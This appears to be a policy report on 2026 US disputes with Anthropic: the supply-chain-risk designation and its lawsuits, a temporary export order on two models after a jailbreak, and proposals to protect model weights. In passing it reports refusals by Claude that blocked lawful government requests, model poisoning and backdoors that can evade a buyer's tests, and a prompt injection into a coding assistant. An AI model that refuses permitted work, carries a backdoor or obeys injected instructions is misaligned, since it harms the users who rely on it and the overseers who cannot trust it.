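The separation does not remove the conflict over software flaws, because the NCSC's parent agency, GCHQ, spies on foreign communications as the NSA does. British officials also handled the December discovery much as the Americans did. According to a report in The Register that Tsai quoted, they confirmed that a previously undisclosed finding affected encryption in current use and said there was "no immediate threat".

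Britain has less influence over the companies because most of the leading labs are American. Its testers depend on those labs for early access to models, and they could see less if an American agency asked a lab to restrict a model or a discovery.

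## When has the US government treated a lab or its models as the security risk?

The US government treated a lab or its models as a security risk twice in 2026, both times involving Anthropic. In March the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use Claude, and part of the resulting exclusion was still in force in late November. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, then lifted the ban after 18 days.

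### The dispute over military use

Until early 2026, the department treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

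In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Emil Michael, the under secretary of war handling the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that existing law was not written to address some of the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

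The department held that a company should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude on the department's terms. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

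Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of War and some others. Just over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

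Michael's four-page risk assessment came afterwards, dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal finding on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Could Anthropic sabotage a military model?

Michael argued in his assessment that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, leaving the department to run "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the risk had grown because the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted a role in approving operations, attacked the department in the press and questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation.

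Anthropic replied that it could not do most of this. It has no access to a model after handing it over, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. The company also had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions, which existed only in the contract.

The "approval role" came from a meeting in December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably see it as a veto. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the military operation.

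By the summer, the government had narrowed its argument. Its lawyers now said that Anthropic might poison a future version of the model, and that this was the true concern rather than real-time access. Poisoning is harder to rule out, because a well-made backdoor can pass a buyer's tests. But any AI supplier could do the same. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies', which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

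Thayer (2026), who works at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, made a better argument for the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer wrote that commanders face real uncertainty when a vendor they depend on "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its product. That is a good reason to buy from another vendor, but the legal question was whether it also made Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

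### Two findings under two laws

Hegseth made one finding under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and, the same day, a second under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, as the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) explains. Both laws require a written justification, but their other safeguards differ:

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Before acting | The Secretary consults procurement officials and tells Congress which milder measures he considered. Department rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence | The agency head notifies the supplier and lets it respond |
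| In an emergency | No separate procedure | The agency head can act first and notify the supplier as soon as practicable |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal court, with some limits | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March. In San Francisco it challenged the § 3252 designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. In Washington it challenged the § 4713 finding, for which Hegseth had used the emergency procedure.

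There was little precedent for either finding. The government generally applied these powers to foreign adversaries, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, a briefing by the law firm Venable. Anthropic said that no administration had ever publicly used the designation against an American company. Outsiders can't be sure how often the department has used the power, because § 3252 allows it to limit what it discloses about a finding. Lawfare pointed out that the same law restricts court review when the department limits disclosure, though it thought Anthropic had several ways around the restriction. The Yale Journal on Regulation described § 4713 as "rarely used".

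Hegseth's ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic had even less legal support. The law firm Venable compared it to the ban on equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which also covered contractors' non-government work. But Congress had written the Huawei ban into law, and Venable knew of no comparable authority for Hegseth's.

### The litigation

On 26 March Judge Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped the government from enforcing the § 3252 designation and the two online orders while the case continued. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The injunction left the department free to do so. Michael called the ruling "a disgrace"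 and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 finding. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's access to AI during an active conflict, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported. They did not decide whether the finding was lawful. They called the questions "novel and difficult", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, and expedited the case.

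Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, without a trial, because the parties did not dispute the main facts. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a chance to respond. She also ruled that the designation fell outside § 3252, which she read as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, not hard bargaining in public by a supplier.

The department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth did not discuss milder measures in his letters to Congress. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for his ban on contractors' commercial dealings. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim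 measures or none.

Michael responded that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the department and for the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right in that the § 4713 finding was still in force and Lin had no power over it.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that finding by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. At the hearing in May she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

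Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not ruled by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction is on hold until the Washington case ends.

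The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and with those contractors for their other work. Oddly, the NSA, which is part of the department, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to news reports that Lin cited.

### How could two courts disagree?

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
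|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk? | An adversary who might covertly sabotage a system | "Any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Did Anthropic pose such a risk? | No. It cannot reach models in use, and the department tests new ones | Yes. It trains restrictions into Claude, and these have blocked government users' requests |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes. Michael's assessment cited the company's "hostile manner through the press" | No. The department objected to the company's refusal of an essential contract term |
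| Was the procedure fair? | No. Anthropic had no warning, and there was no emergency | Yes. Anthropic received prompt notice and could then contest the finding |

The first disagreement comes from the wording of the laws, so both courts could be right about it. But Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements described different threats.

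The courts also looked at different evidence of risk. Lin focused on whether Anthropic could interfere with a model in use or would poison a new one, while the majority focused on behaviour that Anthropic openly trains into Claude. One refusal in the San Francisco record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national-security users. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly, and the company worked with the government to fix the problem. But § 4713 does not clearly require malice, and a model that refuses a soldier's lawful request causes the same problem whatever the developer intended.

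The disagreement about speech is harder to reconcile, because the same officials made both findings on the same day during the same dispute. Lin had more evidence of their motives because she was also reviewing the online posts. The majority could reply that the department acted only after Anthropic rejected the contract term, but Anthropic had also spoken out publicly by then.

The majority's reasoning could apply to other leading labs, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. A court could limit the problem by requiring evidence that a restriction would interfere with a task the agency actually needs done.

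### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 to a limited group. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards meant to block the model's strongest hacking abilities. Within days, specialists at Amazon and five other companies found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

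On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred any foreign national from using its Fable and Mythos models without a licence. Export law can apply inside the United States because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The ban therefore covered foreign customers in New York as well as in Beijing, and even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic could not reliably tell American users from foreign ones among so many users, so it shut off both models for everyone.

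*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could misuse advanced models. The fear was reasonable, since in September Anthropic described a user, probably linked to the Chinese army, whose requests had reached Claude through a Chinese company. But the order also shut out allies. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, pointed out that the government was willing to sell advanced chips to China while keeping Britain from using America's best models.

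The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Officials told Fox Business that it unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic said that the jailbreak worked only in a narrow case and that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few known, minor flaws. It also said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find similar flaws without a jailbreak. The government has not published evidence that would settle the question.

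They also disagreed about the company's response. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and said it had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously. A source close to the company said officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. In a letter that Reuters saw, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

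- look for security risks in the models and address them
- work with the government on protocols for these and future models
- tell the government about malicious activity

Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. A company source said Anthropic had also added a safeguard against the jailbreak.

### Was the export order lawful?

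The Commerce Department withdrew the order before any court ruled on it, and never published its text. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that the most likely legal authority for it was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department tell a company, in a private "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to control chip exports to China, but they concerned particular customers, while this order covered nearly eight billion people.

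An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that export law does not fit chatbots well. A customer who uses Fable over the internet receives only its answers, not its weights. The Commerce Department has previously said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, and a model's future answers do not yet exist. The department could in theory have put the models on its list of controlled items. But in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration's rule that would have created a category for model weights.

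Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the government based it on its own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI carries out such assessments. He denied that a phone call had prompted it, but would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence application, does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

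Speed is an advantage if a dangerous model is already in public use. But skipping the review meant that nobody outside the Commerce Department had to check whether this jailbreak justified a worldwide shutdown. Members of both parties questioned the approach. Rep. Gregory Meeks objected to making policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. When a Republican raised a similar criticism, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

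### Is this a licensing system?

An October 2026 Lawfare article described the administration's approach as a de facto licensing system for AI models. The Pentagon's designation does not support that description, because it limited who could sell to the military but not what Anthropic could release to the public. Any support would have to come from the export order and what followed.

There is a fairly strong case that AI companies now have good reason to ask the government's permission before releasing a model. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". According to S&P Global, Kessler then told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has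 "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they ignore Trump's voluntary process.

Think tanks with different politics have reached similar conclusions. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June executive order set up involuntary preapproval in practice. The foundation backed Anthropic in the Washington case.

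The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, and another Just Security article argued that the administration could not lawfully impose one unless an existing or new statute allowed it. Export law gives the government part of that power. It is supposed to control only what foreigners receive, but it also stopped Americans from using Fable because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A lab that could reliably verify its users' nationality would be less vulnerable to such an order, though it would still lose its foreign customers and the work of its non-citizen staff.

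Anthropic also released Fable without a licence and had to withdraw it three days later, which is closer to a product recall than to licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". A proper licensing law would specify which models need approval, what tests they must pass, how long the government has to decide and how a company can appeal. Under the current arrangement, the government has much of a licensing authority's power over companies that fear another order, but those companies have none of these protections. The framework is secret, so it is unclear how often officials have used that power since July.

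### Was Anthropic the target?

Critics of the June order suspected that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic. Just Security noted that nobody had explained why the government singled out Anthropic's models. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggests that officials had wider concerns. However, OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received an order after its own. Officials' complaints about Anthropic's attitude could explain that difference, as could the fact that Fable was already public.

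In both episodes officials acted within days and justified their decisions partly by a lack of trust in the company. But in March the government saw Anthropic as a possible saboteur, whereas in June it feared what foreigners would do with Anthropic's product. The June concern was closer to the purpose of the law used to address it. The June order was also more disruptive while it lasted, although Anthropic told the court that the March measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

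### Does this weaken the powers against foreign threats?

The D.C. Circuit's ruling strengthens the government's power under § 4713. If the government does not have to show that a supplier is hostile, it can more easily exclude a foreign company that has done nothing wrong so far but whose software worries it. Lin's ruling does little to limit action against foreign companies, because she accepted that the department can often act without warning against foreign actors or in a real emergency. Courts had already set some limits in foreign cases. Lin cited a recent decision in which the D.C. Circuit faulted the department for listing Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, as a Chinese military company without giving it proper notice.

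The designation is more likely to damage the government's credibility. Judges defer to officials on national security partly because they assume the officials' reasons are real. Lin found that the department had changed its reasons and that its stated ones appeared to be a pretext. A Chinese company challenging a well-founded designation can now quote her. Contractors may also take the label less seriously if it can mean either a compromised product or a failed negotiation.

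Officials' attention is also limited. As of July, the Commerce Department had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global. Strikingly, the department's boldest use of export controls in that time was against an American company. The dispute with Anthropic cannot explain the gap, which began months earlier.

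The government could have handled the military's concern about suppliers with less risk to its security powers. It could have stopped buying Claude, as Lin said, or written the same requirement into every AI contract. Memorandum 11 took an approach similar to the second option in June, ordering agencies to make sure no vendor can disable or secretly change a model that American forces depend on.

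The labs also need to be willing to tell the government what their models can do. Anthropic had publicly stressed the dangers of Mythos, and the security researcher Peter Girnus argued in a post on X, quoted by Kahn, that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. Other labs could conclude that it is safer to disclose less. That had not happened by December, when Anthropic and OpenAI said they had promptly told the government about the weaknesses their models had found in widely used encryption.

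## What would it mean to treat model training as critical infrastructure?

The laws that the US government used against Anthropic in 2026 allow it to stop buying a model or restrict who may use one, but not to make a lab protect its models from theft. Some analysts want to fill this gap by declaring AI critical infrastructure, but in the United States that status alone mostly brings advice and free services. Binding duties come from separate laws, many of which apply to data centres instead of labs.

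### What the status does in the United States

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Presidential directives recognise 16 sectors, each with at least one lead agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). For example, the Treasury leads on finance and the Environmental Protection Agency leads on water. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, leads or co-leads ten sectors.

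AI is not one of the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors, but a frontier lab can make a good case that it already belongs to the information technology sector. That sector includes software developers and service providers, and owners and operators generally identify themselves as members of a sector.

Membership in a critical infrastructure sector brings companies more help than obligations. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, describes a special category of company that gets priority for federal resources, including incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence, often for free.

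Where a sector does have firm duties, Congress has usually imposed them in a separate law. A statute on the grid lets the Secretary of Energy give electricity companies orders in a grid emergency. Chemical plants had to meet anti-terrorism standards until July 2023, when Congress let the programme expire. The chemical industry is still a critical sector, but CISA can now only encourage plants to keep up the same measures.

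Under a 2022 law, many operators across all the critical sectors may soon have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the review was still pending on 10 November, so only federal civilian agencies have to report for now. The proposed rule covers organisations above a certain size in any critical sector, so a large lab might have to report even if AI never becomes a sector of its own.

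The system AI would join is in some disarray. In March 2025 the administration abolished the legal framework that let companies and agencies discuss weaknesses confidentially. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, arrived in July 2026, and a former CISA official told CyberScoop it was an open question whether the new framework would work better. Montgomery (2026) told a House subcommittee in April that CISA was operating at less than half its capacity. By September, however, the agency was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026).

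### Britain and the European Union

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, the first addition to the list since 2015. The designation gave operators a dedicated team of officials and priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and the emergency services, but imposed no new legal duties.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, regulates data centres of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Any site that can train a frontier model is far above both thresholds. Operators must manage security risks, give first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and report fully within 72. The maximum fine is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bill does not list AI developers as a regulated group, so it covers a lab only if the lab runs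 a data centre or falls into another regulated category, such as critical suppliers.

One of the European Union's two sets of rules, the network-security directive NIS2, covers cloud companies and data-centre operators and sets reporting deadlines much like the British ones. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and many were late.

The other set applies to the labs themselves. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Each signatory has to state which attackers its defences are meant to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and "other expected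 threat actors". A lab that expects state hackers should therefore plan for them, but the code sets no minimum security level like RAND's SL4.

Of these rules, the AI Act comes closest to treating a model itself as something the law must protect, though it does not call models critical infrastructure.

### The data centre, the training run, the weights or the company?

"Model training" could mean several things, and the definition determines who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose a lab rents a data centre for three months to train a model, and a foreign intelligence service bribes one of the lab's engineers, who copies the finished weights through the lab's own account.

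| What the law covers | Who has the main duty | Was this theft their responsibility? | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data centre | The landlord | Probably not. The power stayed on and nobody broke in | The lab's staff, accounts and offices |
| The training run | The lab and the landlord, for three months | Yes, if the engineer acts before the run ends | The same weights a day later |
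| The weights | Anyone who holds a copy | Yes. The lab failed to control access | Training methods and other research secrets |
| The company | The lab | Yes | Weaknesses at the landlord, unless the contract covers them |

A law on data centres is the easiest to write, because a building has an address, an owner and a measurable power supply. But it would not cover the insiders and stolen credentials that RAND's specialists considered among the most likely routes to the model weights.

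A law on model weights would apply to anyone who holds a copy, including cloud companies and government customers. It would have to specify which weights it covers, since a compressed or slightly retrained copy may be almost as valuable as the original. A law on the companies that develop models would also cover algorithmic insights, but it would have to define which companies qualify. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) suggested covering developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research.

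*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that the president declare labs, weights, data centres, chip factories and the services that deliver models to customers a single critical sector. A sector that wide would leave few gaps, but chip factories and research labs have little in common to coordinate. Hayden also predicted that agencies would fight over which of them should lead it. The advocacy group favours CISA, but the Commerce and Treasury departments have lately done more to shape AI policy.

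### Does the status suit theft?

Infrastructure policy exists mainly to keep services running. A spy who copies a model's weights interrupts nothing, so theft does not fit easily into a definition based on "incapacity or destruction". CISA's own test for a new sector also asks whether "disruptions" would be debilitating. Even the American guidelines for sentencing hackers reserve their extra penalty for those who disrupt critical infrastructure or interfere with it significantly. (Britain's definition suits theft better, because it covers the "loss or compromise" of an asset and counts harm to national security.)

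Protecting against disruption can also conflict with protecting against theft. An electricity company becomes more resilient by adding spare equipment and alternative routes, but spare copies of a model's weights give thieves more targets.

Incident reporting is the part of infrastructure policy that suits theft best, but the rules treat a quiet theft very differently:

| Rule | Who has to report | Deadline | Does a quiet theft of weights count? |
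|---|---|---|---|
| US incident-reporting rule, as proposed | Large organisations in critical sectors | 72 hours | Probably, as a serious loss of confidentiality |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days | Only if someone dies or is injured as a result |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | 5 days | Yes |
| British bill, as introduced | Data-centre operators | 24 hours, then 72 | Perhaps, but the lab itself may have no duty |

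All of these deadlines start when the victim learns of the theft or has reason to suspect it, so a theft that goes unnoticed doesn't trigger them.

People who favour designation reply that a state might sabotage a model, or the site that runs it, as well as steal it, and that more of society depends on these systems every year. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. Many products also rely on the same few models, so a flaw in one model can affect many products. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed only because they contained a syntax error.

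Government policy is adding to this dependence. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told federal agencies and infrastructure operators to build AI into their daily work, as American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out. A government that urges a water company to rely on a model has reason to care whether the model keeps working.

This is a good argument for protecting the services that run finished models, but a weaker one for protecting training. Sabotaging a training run only delays the next model, while hospitals and banks go on using the current one. The delay could matter a great deal in a contest with China, but it is not the kind of sudden breakdown that infrastructure policy was meant to prevent. Training and running models are not fully separate, however, because labs often use the same kinds of chips for both, and sometimes the same sites.

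Infrastructure policy could still help protect training from physical threats. The large transformers that supply a data centre with power can take months or even years to replace, and many stand in lightly guarded substations owned by utilities. A lab can't post guards at these substations, but the government can work with the utilities to protect them.

The Biden administration also set a precedent against a separate AI sector in 2024, when it considered and rejected new sectors for space systems and the bioeconomy. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI is different because it has unusual weaknesses, such as data poisoning and the theft of weights, and no regulator whose powers match the risk. It is right about the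 weaknesses, but its case also rests on AI being part of finance, energy and government, which is close to the reason officials gave for rejecting space.

A new sector may not be necessary. According to Hayden, ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. That could give the main labs most of the practical benefits without a long argument over what the AI sector includes.

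### The options, from lightest to heaviest

| Option | Main example | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 |
| Sharing information on threats | The 2015 federal law that protects companies that share | Protection runs only to 11 December |
| Mandatory security standards | Anthropic's June framework | A company's proposal |
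| Federal oversight of frontier models | SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | None is law |
| Planning by the Pentagon | Rep. Harrigan's defence-bill amendment | Offered in June |
| A publicly funded push for SL5 | Nevo's "sprint" | A proposal, though Memorandum 11 offers some of the same help |
| State-guarded or state-run training | Government-owned SL5 data centres | A proposal |

**Disclosure.** SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or changes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that nearly all the state and international frameworks it compared require security measures such as protecting weights. Disclosure puts pressure on a lab with an obviously poor plan, and a lab that lies about its plan risks a penalty. But disclosure does not stop spies, and a plan detailed enough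 for outsiders to judge might help them.

**Information sharing.** Legal protection matters because a company that shares details of an attack may worry about lawsuits or antitrust rules. OpenAI learned of the 2024 phishing campaign against its staff from an outside source, and a warning like that can protect every lab the same group is targeting. Sharing is less useful against an operation that a state has designed for a single target.

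Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protection to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). But Rand Paul, chair of the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). The White House has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which uses models such as Mythos to find flaws and tell defenders about them. S&P Global (2026) describes its aim as protecting critical infrastructure, so Gold Eagle uses the labs' models as tools rather than protecting them as assets.

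Anthropic's framework would require developers to maintain a security programme covering model weights, training systems and internal processes. They would have to test their defences regularly with simulated attacks, tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found, and report any theft of weights within 15 days, even if no one had been hurt. Outside evaluators with special access to the models would need the same level of protection.

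This rule would hinder state hackers more than disclosure would, because a lab would have to find and fix its weaknesses. How much more depends on the standard. Anthropic wants programmes "robust to external and insider threats" and scaled to the harm a theft could do, but names no security level. Its own protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that target it specifically. A strict regulator could therefore find Anthropic in breach of the rule it proposed, while a lenient one could decide that today's defences are good enough. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

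**Federal bills.** Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Their main concern is what a model might do, not who might steal it:

- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. That is the right stage for protecting a model from theft, though the evaluators would be further targets for recruitment. The draft would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow, which could give defences time to catch up. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would arrive in mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January.
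- Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator could refuse approval to a badly protected lab if security were one of the conditions. But a check at release comes too late for a model that a spy copied months earlier.
- Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent auditors and sets no binding federal safety standards. It would reduce a lab's exposure only if the auditors examined security and the lab acted on what they found.

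An earlier draft by Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, from June, dealt with theft more directly. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, it would have ordered studies of the security of model weights and data centres and renewed the threat-sharing law to 2035. The studies alone would not have protected anything, but they might have given Congress the facts to write a standard.

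The prospects for all of these are uncertain. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The White House is moving faster without legislation. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. However, a safety audit may not cover security.

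**The defence bill.** Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, which makes it an attractive place to put proposals that might stall on their own. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have the Pentagon prepare strategies to protect weights and "core insights" from well-resourced adversaries, including states. It would also have the Pentagon consider borrowing from the rules that guard nuclear-weapons secrets, and assess the value of running its own centralised, highly secure project to build advanced AI.

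The amendment, as Harrigan offered it, requires plans and studies but places no security duty on labs, so it would leave their exposure unchanged at first. Nuclear-style rules, if the government later adopted them, would sharply reduce the number of people a spy could usefully approach. They would also cover ideas, which rules about data centres cannot do.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, proposed a publicly funded national programme to develop the tools that SL5 requires. He gives two reasons why labs will not spend enough on their own. First, a company bears only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. Second, a lab that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

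The programme would fund tamper-resistant hardware and safer software, and help companies screen staff. Every quarter, teams led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with zero-days, break-ins and deception. Nevo aims to have the tools ready without making every lab use them at once. This keeps the choice open and avoids slowing AI research now, but a lab's exposure would fall only when it adopted the tools, either voluntarily or because the government required it.

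**State-guarded training.** The last stage of Nevo's plan is a set of SL5 data centres that the government would own and run with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories. The Pentagon or the Energy Department would start with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train them. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Only vetted people needed to run them would have physical access.

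This option would change a lab's exposure the most. It would help protect the weights from foreign intelligence services with guards, counterintelligence officers and government vetting, which no lab can arrange alone. It would not protect research ideas that staff discussed elsewhere, or copies of the weights that the lab moved off-site to serve customers. It would also gather the most valuable models in a few well-known places, which an enemy might try to bomb.

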